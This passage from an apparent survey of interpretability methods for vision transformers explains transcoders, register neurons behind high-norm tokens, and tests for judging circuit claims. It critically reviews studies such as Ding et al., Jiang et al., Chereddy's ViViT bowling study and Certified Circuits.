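Neurons score nearly as well as learned features, and people inspecting both by hand found meaningful units about equally often. However, an untrained model, which computes nothing useful, scores only 0.03 below the trained neurons on sparse probing (last row), so this benchmark is weak evidence that a unit explains the computation. Neurons are also awkward as an explanation because ten of them account for just 16% of the variation in the layer's output (fourth row), so a complete account of one token would have to include many more.

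Ye and colleagues also compared individual units and found that most transcoder features have no similar neuron in the layer the transcoder imitates. They suggest that the transcoder may be producing features the layer does not have. Alternatively, the layer may spread one feature over many neurons, so that no single neuron resembles it. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a vision transformer.

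### How a transcoder works

A transcoder is a second network that imitates one feed-forward layer. It takes the same input x and tries to produce the same output with only a few active features:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the four sets of weights to minimize $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2$ over many tokens. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input. Its features therefore describe the contents of the residual stream at one point, whereas a transcoder's features describe a step from input to output. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has one vector for detecting (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and one for writing (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). There are many more features than neurons, and training pushes the transcoder to use only a few of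 them on each token.

The imitation is never perfect. The difference,

$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x),$$

is the error term. If the layer writes 10 units along the "zebra" direction and the transcoder writes 9.2, the error contains the remaining 0.8. Adding e(x) back gives exactly the original output on that image. In a circuit the error becomes a node of its own, like the error of a sparse autoencoder, so a circuit with large error nodes explains little.

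Transcoders make the link between two features easy to calculate. Suppose feature s in an early layer has activation $z_s$ and writing vector $d_s$, so it adds $z_s d_s$ to the residual stream. Feature t in a later layer computes its activation by multiplying the stream by its detecting vector $r_t$. The residual stream is a sum, so the part of t's activation that comes straight from s is

$$z_s\,(r_t \cdot d_s).$$

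If "stripes" has activation 3 and its dot product with "zebra" is 0.4, "stripes" contributes 1.2 to "zebra". On a photograph where "stripes" reaches 5, it contributes 2.0. The dot product is the same on every image because it depends only on the transcoders' weights. But in a graph built from residual-stream features, the slope between two features is computed through the real feed-forward layer, so it changes from image to image.

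If the features sit on different tokens, an attention head must carry the influence. For a head that gives weight $A_{ij}$ to token j when it updates token i, the link becomes

$$z_s(j)\;A_{ij}\;\, r_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_s.$$

Suppose the feature "stripes" has activation 3 on a flank patch. With an attention weight of 0.25 and a matrix product of 0.8, it contributes 3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6 to the feature "zebra" on the class token. The contributions from all earlier features, the error terms, the image patches and the constants add up exactly to the activation of the target feature t, as long as the attention weights, the layer normalisation divisors and the set of features that TopK keeps stay fixed.

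The last condition has the same effect as freezing the gate of a GELU, and it leaves out the nonlinear part of the feed-forward layer. A transcoder's weights still show some of that part. For example, if negative activations are set to zero, a feature with weight 1 on both "green" and "round" and a constant of −1.5 has activation 0.5 when both properties equal 1, and it is off when only one is present. A gradient taken on one photograph does not show this rule. The rule is less clean with TopK, because whether the feature stays active also depends on the other features at that token. A feature with activation 0.5 may be kept on a plain background and dropped on a busy one.

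### Transcoders on images

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, trained transcoders for all 12 feed-forward layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and of DINOv2-base. To find out how a model recognises a concept with no appearance of its own, such as "angry", they collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 such concepts. They hypothesised that the model relies on concrete stand-ins, for example fire or a frowning face.

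The transcoders reproduce the layers well. They were trained only on ImageNet photographs, but on the icons they explained 92.2% of the variance in CLIP's feed-forward outputs, averaged over layers, and 98.0% in DINOv2's. Ding and colleagues then replaced all 12 of CLIP's feed-forward layers with transcoders at once and left out the error terms. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%, and the top prediction stayed the same on 90.2% of images. This test is much harder than measuring the faithfulness of residual-stream circuits, which leaves the original feed-forward layers running.

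However, the transcoders were allowed many active features, 1,024 at every token. A token in these models has 768 entries, so 768 independent directions are enough to write any output. A description that uses 1,024 features per token is also not much shorter than one that uses the original layer's 3,072 neurons. The study does not report how good the reconstruction would be with 50 or 100 active features, which matters more for interpretation.

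For each icon, Ding and colleagues built a circuit by tracing positive links back from the concept's score, averaging activations over patches. The circuits had 162 features on average. Features for colours and simple shapes received most of the credit in every layer, but the share for objects and lettering grew in later layers. When an icon contained a written word, CLIP's circuits often ran from visual features to features for text. This was much less common in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

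The intervention added noise to the outputs of the features that carried the most credit. At the highest noise level, the probability of the right concept typically fell by a factor of between 4 and 30, depending on how much of the circuit received noise. Adding noise to the same number of features from outside the circuit changed that probability by less than 1%. But the control did not match the features' activity. About 95% of features are inactive on any given image, so most of the control features probably had no part in the computation. A control drawn from active features would better test whether the tracing picked the right ones.

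In a second test, Ding and colleagues kept a circuit and disturbed all other features, and the score was no better than with a random set of the same size. They then restored outside features, starting with the most active. Restoring 3% brought back half of the score, and restoring 4% brought back 98%. They conclude that the circuit is a backbone that needs only a small supplement. If the percentage refers to all 590,000 or so features in the model, though, 4% is about 23,600 features, which is more than a hundred times the size of the circuit and roughly four fifths of all the features active on an image. The experiment does support the narrower claim that the model performs poorly without the features in the circuit, because restoring the same outside features brought back less than a quarter of the score when a random set replaced the circuit.

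The links have been tested less. Ding and colleagues derive the influence that passes directly through the residual stream, and for paths through attention they refer to earlier work on transcoders. They add noise to whole features, which disturbs every link from a feature at once. Changing "fire" and checking whether a particular later feature changes by $z_s\,(r_t \cdot d_s)$ would test the arithmetic that distinguishes transcoders from other methods.

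*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) describes transcoders for Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The transcoders imitate the feed-forward layers of the language model, which receives image tokens from a separate vision transformer, so they show what happens to visual information after it leaves the vision transformer. They have 48 active features per token, which makes them far sparser than those of Ding and colleagues. Transcoders trained on text and images explained more variance in every layer than those trained on text only, and the gap was widest in the middle of the network. Each kind was scored on its own type of data, so the comparison is only approximate.

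The researchers traced how the model completed "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. When they suppressed mid-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activated those they had found for Earth, the model's later features and its answer changed to Earth. Another graph covers a picture of a six-fingered hand, on which the model counts five fingers. The graph runs from features for the appearance of a hand to features for the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six. They suspect that the vision transformer fails to pass on information about the extra finger, but the graph alone cannot confirm that.

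They ran all these interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers, and judged the results by looking at a few examples. The tests therefore show that the substitute model behaves as the graph predicts. Testing whether Gemma does too would require adding the same vectors to the original model's residual stream. The graphs also contain many near-duplicate visual features, possibly because separate transcoders for each layer learn the same feature repeatedly.

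### High-norm tokens

Researchers have explained a few feed-forward neurons more completely by starting from an oddity in attention maps. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that DINOv2's attention maps have bright spots in featureless areas, such as plain sky. The tokens at these spots are unusually long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most output tokens have a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceed 150.

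The high-norm tokens appear around layer 15 of 40, on patches that look almost the same as their neighbours. They emerge only after about a third of training and, in DINOv2, only in the three largest of six model sizes. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the high-norm tokens contain.

| What the classifier predicts from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
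|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token has lost much of the information about its own patch and holds information about the whole image instead. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model reuses unneeded patches as scratch space. The probes alone could not establish this, because a token may hold information that no later layer uses.

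They got better evidence by training new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised model DeiT-III. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, and they settled on four. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that locates objects from the model's internal vectors improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% correct on one dataset.

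Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the measurements on more models. They found high-norm tokens in small models too, such as DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, so model size alone does not determine whether these tokens form. They also found bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2-L at tokens with ordinary norms. Anyone explaining a head from its attention map should therefore check the token norms too, because a head that attends strongly to a patch of sky may be reading a token that the model uses as scratch space.

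### The neurons that produce them

Retraining a model with registers shows that it needs somewhere to put these vectors, but doesn't show which part of the network creates them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces them, mainly in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, to a few neurons.

They first recorded the largest patch norm after every attention layer and every feed-forward layer, averaged over 1,000 images. This norm jumped after the feed-forward layer of layer 6, and the class token began to attend strongly to single patches right afterwards. They then compared that layer's neuron activations at the highest-norm patch and at a random patch. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the high-norm patch. Maps of where these neurons fired matched the positions of all the high-norm tokens in an image, including the weaker ones.

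From this, Jiang and colleagues built a simple search that finds the high-norm positions in a set of images, averages each neuron's activation at those positions in the layers before the norms rise, and returns the ten neurons with the highest averages. They call these register neurons. So far the evidence is only a correlation, because the neurons might just respond to whatever causes the high norms.

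For each register neuron, the researchers take its highest activation in the image, write that value at a token of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. For example, a neuron that fired at 9 on a patch of sky would now fire at 9 on the zebra's ear. The high norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen token, and the other patches returned to normal. Changing random neurons had little effect. The researchers could produce high-norm tokens in any number and arrangement, including a heart shape.

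Setting the register neurons to zero at all tokens lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Moving their activations to an extra token outside the image, initialized to zeros, left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. The ablation alone shows only that the neurons matter. Together, the two results show that the model needs the high-norm vector but that its accuracy does not depend on which token holds it.

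The extra token also behaves like a trained register. In DINOv2-L, a linear classifier using the new token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as with the original high-norm patches, compared with 73.3% for a central patch. Object localization on one dataset rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a version trained with registers. For OpenCLIP, the same measure rose only from 30.8% to 30.9%.

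If a token loses the information about its own patch when it receives the high norm, then moving the norm onto a patch should hide what is there. Jiang and colleagues tested this on photographs with a misleading word written on the object. They located the text automatically and moved the register activations onto those patches. This reduced the share of images on which the word misled OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text in the image reduced it to 7.6%, so changing about 0.02% of the neurons worked as well as removing the word.

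Register neurons are easy to miss with the other methods in this section. They don't respond to any particular image content, so labels based on the images that activate them would be useless. They act at least partly through the keys of later heads, since the class token attends to whichever token they fire on. Second-order effects omit this path, and so does a backward pass with frozen attention. Even without freezing, gradient estimates of their importance are probably poor, because switching them off changes the token a lot, and the error of attribution patching grows with the size of the change.

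Why the neurons activate on uniform patches remains unexplained. Jiang and colleagues did not analyse the neurons' input weights, and they note that attention layers or position embeddings may also help create the high norms. One could start by writing a register neuron's input on a patch of sky as a sum of contributions from earlier modules, then finding which contributions raise the input there but not on the zebra.

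## Judging a claim about what a module does

Suppose a paper reports that the feed-forward layer in block 9 turns "graffiti", "wheel" and "container" into "freight car". A reviewer can check this with six tests, roughly in order of difficulty: sufficiency, necessity, comparison with random parts of the model, specificity to freight cars, stability across images and training runs, and prediction on new inputs. The paper also has to state which images, output measure and replacement activations it used, because different choices can reverse the result.

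### Keeping the parts, then removing them

A sufficiency test replaces everything outside the claimed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. If the freight car logit collapses, the claim leaves out something the model needs. If it survives, the strength of the evidence depends on how tightly the test restricted the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the test on circuits from five language models. If a circuit includes an edge from a head in block 3 to the feed-forward layer in block 9, an edge-level test keeps only that connection from the head, while a source-level test keeps every connection that leaves it. Source-level testing raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

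Żukowska and colleagues' definition of a faithful circuit says that the measure used to judge the circuit should differ from the one used to select its edges. Passing even a strict test does not show that the model normally relies on the circuit's parts, or that the links between them are right. Kim and colleagues' circuits, for example, scored far higher on faithfulness than on causality.

A necessity test removes the parts claimed to produce a behaviour and leaves everything else running. If the behaviour survives, either the parts do not matter or others can replace them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies this test to language models in which most weights are zero. It finds that performance collapses without the parts it claims are relevant, though it still describes its circuits as far from fully faithful.

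Removing a whole feed-forward layer may damage the recognition of every class, so a collapse in the freight car score doesn't show that the layer detects freight cars specifically.

### Random parts and other behaviours

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, separate these possibilities in five language models and six tasks, from addition to general-knowledge questions. For each circuit, they draw a random set of components from the rest of the model, with the same number of attention heads and feed-forward layers. They then define

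$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}.$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% without the random set and to 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. A value near zero means that removing the same number of similar parts at random would do as much damage. Circuits for a logic task scored low, although the same components recurred from one example to the next. The random set should also be about as active as the circuit, which was the weak point in the comparison by Ding and colleagues. If a circuit passes this test, its parts matter more than most, but they may matter for everything the model does, not just this task.

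A specificity test removes the circuit for one behaviour and measures the damage to others. With circuits from EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With RelP the gap was 5.4 points. Feed-forward layers are a large part of the reason for this low specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. A whole feed-forward layer that matters for classifying zebras may therefore not be specific to zebras. The register neurons of Jiang and colleagues would probably fail this test too, since removing them lowers accuracy across ImageNet.

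Li and Subramani suggest that shared components may be a strength of the model, which could reuse a few general operations for many tasks. A shared layer can still take part in recognising zebras, but finding out how requires finer units. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points for EAP-IG. However, passing this test shows only which behaviour depends on the neurons, not what they compute.

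### Other images, other runs, new predictions

Neuron circuits were unstable across examples. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and measured what share of each circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The median was 3.9% for neurons and 88.6% for heads and feed-forward layers. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits.

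Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace part of this instability to patching itself. Even exact patching effects vary so much between inputs that their average depends on which inputs are in the dataset. They recommend resampling the dataset many times, repeating the whole search each time and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap, much as Żukowska and colleagues did for Vi-CD.

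The scoring method can affect the resulting circuit more than the images do. Li and Subramani measured a similarity of 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, compared with 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Finding different circuits in different searches does not prove that the model uses several mechanisms. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that copy a repeated sequence of words, using common words in some searches and rare ones in others. The circuits looked different, but edges found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. It is safer to interpret only the edges that recur in most runs. But stability alone is weak evidence, because a search can make the same mistake every time.

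The last test is whether the account correctly predicts the module's behavior on images not used to find the circuit. If the feed-forward layer in block 9 needs both "graffiti" and "container" to activate its "freight car" output, then graffiti on a house should not activate that output. An account that gets such cases wrong has probably picked up a coincidence in the original photographs. Results for single images are important because averages can hide failures. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a well-known circuit for completing names in GPT-2 matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Passing this test supports the account only for the kind of image tested, and a rival account may make the same predictions for those images.

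### A strike and a gutter ball

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) makes a claim that suits these tests. The study examines ViViT, a 12-layer vision transformer for video whose tokens each cover 16 × 16 pixels over two frames. It compares two bowling clips, one ending in a strike and the other in a gutter ball. The model labels both "bowling", so it does not need the outcome to classify them.

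Chereddy treats the difference between the model's activations on the two clips as a signal of success versus failure. Its length grows from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer. Chereddy then copies one module's output from the strike run into the gutter run and measures how much of the last-layer difference appears.

| Layer | Attention layer | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
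| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

From these results, Chereddy concludes that attention layers are "evidence gatherers" and feed-forward layers are "concept composers".

There is a reasonable case for this conclusion. The numbers come from interventions, not gradient estimates. Because the two clips have the same label, the signal can't simply be the predicted class. The feed-forward layer also outperformed the attention layer in six of the seven blocks. The claim fits the architecture, since only attention can bring information about the pins to another token, and a neuron can respond to a combination of properties. Chereddy presents the work as a case study and acknowledges that the circuit might depend on background textures in these two clips.

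No single module is sufficient to recover the whole signal. An earlier draft that Chereddy submitted to the forum LessWrong reported more than 100% recovery for every feed-forward layer from layer 4 on, and concluded that each could create the entire signal. The paper now gives 42% to 60% for layers 4 to 9, although a figure caption still calls these layers "causally sufficient". They recover 2 to 14 percentage points more than attention, but in layer 10 attention recovers more. One pair of clips and one random seed are not enough to tell whether a 2-point lead is meaningful.

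The measure itself adds to the doubt:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\|\Delta_{\text{patch}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{strike}}\|}\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\Delta_{\text{patch}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{strike}}\big)\times 100\%.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{strike}}$ is the difference between the two clips in the last layer, and $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the change the patch causes there. The formula compares their lengths and uses direction only to decide the sign. Suppose the signal is (10, 0) and the patch changes the activation by (1, 6). The formula gives 61%, but the patch has restored only 10% of the signal, and the rest of the change is in another direction. A change of (1, 12) would count as 120%. Dividing the dot product of the two changes by the squared length of $\Delta_{\text{strike}}$ would give 10% in both cases.

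In the paper's ablation, Chereddy set to zero the 313 tokens, a tenth of the total, that contributed most to the "bowling" logit. The logit fell from 17.00 to 16.66 on the strike clip and from 16.52 to 16.50 on the gutter clip, which shows that the classification does not depend on those tokens. The ablation provides no evidence about the outcome signal or about whether the feed-forward layers are necessary, because Chereddy did not remove any module or measure the signal afterwards.

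The study has no random baseline, no test of specificity and only one pair of clips. The two clips differ in much more than the outcome, and the activation difference includes everything that differs. A linear classifier could tell them apart perfectly from layer 0, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences. The activation difference grows in later layers, which is supposed to reflect something more meaningful, but the difference between any two clips may grow as modules add to the residual stream. Repeating the measurements on two strikes from different alleys would show how much of the growth and the recovery is unrelated to the outcome.

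### Composing a signal or passing it on

Even a recovery of 100% would not show that a layer composes anything. If we copied all the initial tokens of the strike clip into the gutter run, we would recover the whole signal because the two runs would then be identical, even though those tokens contain only pixel and position information. Patching a module's output shows that the output carries information later modules can use, but not where that information came from.

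Suppose a feed-forward layer adds 2 units along a "strike" direction whenever the clip shows a bowling strike. The layer might be a composer, which detects that the ball reaches the pins and that the pins fall, and adds the signal only when both are true. Or it might be a relay, which repeats a "strike" signal written by an earlier module. Patching gives the same result in both cases, but changing the layer's input gives different results.

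| Intervention | Output of a relay | Output of a composer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the layer's output from the strike run into the gutter run | 2 | 2 |
| In the strike run, delete "strike" from the layer's input | 0 | 2 |
| In the gutter run, add "ball reaches pins" to the input | 0 | 0 |
| In the gutter run, add "pins fall" to the input | 0 | 0 |
| In the gutter run, add both to the input | 0 | 2 |

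The last three rows need candidate features, which a sparse autoencoder could supply. Edited videos in which the ball reaches the pins but the pins stay up would test the same idea without features. If the model stores "strike" along several directions and the deletion in the second row removes only one, a relay may look like a composer.

Another experiment is to feed the strike tokens to the layer while holding every GELU neuron's gate at its value in the gutter run. The layer is then linear, so it can only pass on or add up what is already in the token. If "strike" still appears in the output, the layer doesn't need its nonlinearity to produce it. If the signal disappears, the layer needs some neurons to switch on or off. That result fits composition, but it also fits a neuron that fires when an existing "strike" signal exceeds a threshold.

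The recoveries in ViViT don't show whether the modules form a chain of relays or a chain of composers. The 14 modules' recoveries add up to 672% of the signal, so their effects must overlap. One cause may be that patching layer 4 also changes what later layers write, so the same information is counted several times. That would happen in either kind of chain.

### Choices that change the verdict

Miller and colleagues list six choices that an ablation experiment involves: the size of the units, whether to ablate whole units or connections, the replacement value, the tokens, the direction of the patch, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had made the same choices.

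The name-completion circuit originally had a faithfulness of 87%, measured by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages. Changing how the ablation was done moved the score above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections at the tokens the circuit specifies, which most closely matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations.

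Even averaging before or after dividing changes the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25 gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

The choice of replacement also affects which parts belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. An attention head in it needs only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. If we replace the head's input with its value from another text, the head still receives the right positions, so the connection seems unnecessary. If we replace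 the input with zeros, the head fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit. An earlier evaluation tested search methods that use replacements from other texts, but took the circuit for zeros as the correct answer. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both the search and the correct answer, all three search methods recovered the right circuit perfectly.

### What a certificate covers

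*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against one source of instability, the choice of images. The method works with any circuit search. For each class, it starts with 50 photographs, drops each one with a probability of 0.6 and runs the search on the rest. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps only the units that, after allowing for sampling error, appear in more than 95% of searches.

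With high confidence, the decision about each certified unit then stays the same after up to r changes to the image set, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

$\tau$ is the required share of searches and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of dropping an image. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the result is 1.17, which rounds down to r = 1. The guarantee therefore covers adding, removing or swapping one photograph out of 50. A larger r needs more photographs, about 1,000 per class for r = 59.

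On ResNet-101, a convolutional network, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet, against 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. But a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes too, so a circuit that beats the model by 17 points is suspicious. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. The circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which suggests that they favour their class whatever the image shows. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show whether they do.

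The method improved accuracy much less on ViT-B/16, where the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 points. The candidates were the 768 output channels of each feed-forward layer, each treated as one unit across all tokens, so the experiment provides no evidence about attention heads.

Certified circuits barely varied across 40 random seeds, with an average overlap of 97%. The seeds changed only which subsets of the same photographs the method drew, so this is a weaker test than Vi-CD's, which used new photographs. The certificate also applies to the search, not the model, so a search that always returned the same channels regardless of the photographs would pass easily.

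Stability can conflict with faithfulness. Certification removed units that respond to hands and wrists from the circuit for digital watches, which Anani and colleagues count as an advantage. But if the model uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful circuit should include those units.

### Features that change with the seed

Claims about features are also unstable because the features themselves depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders, the kind Kim and colleagues use, depended more on the seed than an older type did, even at the same sparsity.

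This instability does limited damage. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in another training run. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of activations and the preservation of the language model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect individually. Unstable features can still reflect something real. Suppose a vision transformer stores the tilt of an edge in a two-dimensional plane. One autoencoder may describe the plane with features for "left" and "right", and another with "steep" and "shallow", but both pairs cover the same plane.

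A reviewer can ask the researchers to rebuild the circuit with a second autoencoder. If that autoencoder has no feature corresponding to "graffiti", the edge from "graffiti" to "freight car" is in doubt. Removing the whole subspace that both autoencoders share is a fairer test of the model than removing a single feature.

### Fewer edges, more nodes

Circuit size can also mislead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports compact circuits in sparse language models, which suggests that sparse vision transformers might also be easier to understand. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on DeiT-III B/16, a supervised vision transformer, by removing up to 90% of its weights and training it briefly to recover accuracy. The main comparison uses the model with 70% of its weights removed, which reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.7% for the original.

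For each of 100 classes, Zhang learned which parts of the network to keep and replaced the others with their average activations. Circuits in the pruned model contained 12.9% of the edges, compared with 32.4% in the original. But they used 41.6% of the nodes instead of 29.0%, so the computation was spread over more units. Part of the drop in edges is automatic, because pruning leaves fewer to choose from. If both percentages refer to the original network's edges, the pruned circuit uses about 43% of the edges that survived pruning.

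Zhang's quality score multiplies a circuit's accuracy by the share of the network that it leaves out, and it rises from 0.602 to 0.780 with pruning. Zhang defines that share in terms of nodes, but the reported values match the edge percentages. If the score were calculated with nodes, the original model would score higher than the pruned one, at about 0.63 compared with 0.52.

The other measures showed no consistent benefit. Neurons and autoencoder features in the pruned models were about as mixed as before, and heatmaps improved slightly, but not steadily, with light pruning. These results show that a smaller circuit is not necessarily easier to explain. They do not contradict the work on language models, because Zhang pruned a finished network instead of training a sparse one from the start.

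Comparing circuit sizes between vision studies is risky because the studies replace removed units with different values. Anani and colleagues use zeros, Zhang uses averages, and Żukowska and colleagues use activations from an inpainted photograph. A channel with the same large output on every image could be essential in the first test and irrelevant in the other two.

### Models with a known answer

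Running tests on a model whose mechanism is known in advance would show which tests can be trusted. For text, Tracr provides such models, although the correct circuit still depends on the replacement value. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different parts of the network, then checked that their circuit search found the difference. This check makes their failure to find separate mechanisms for common and rare words more convincing.

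The four vision studies compared here (Anani, Zhang, Żukowska and Chereddy) evaluate methods by accuracy, ablation effects or similar stand-ins rather than against a known answer. Zhang names the lack of ground-truth annotations as a limitation.

A vision version of Makou and colleagues' control seems feasible. One could render clips in which the ball's path, the fall of the pins and the background vary independently, and train a small video transformer to report strikes. Intervening on the inputs of its layers would show which layer combines the path with the fall. If patching gave the same score to a layer that only passes information along, recovery percentages like those for ViViT could not support a claim about composition.
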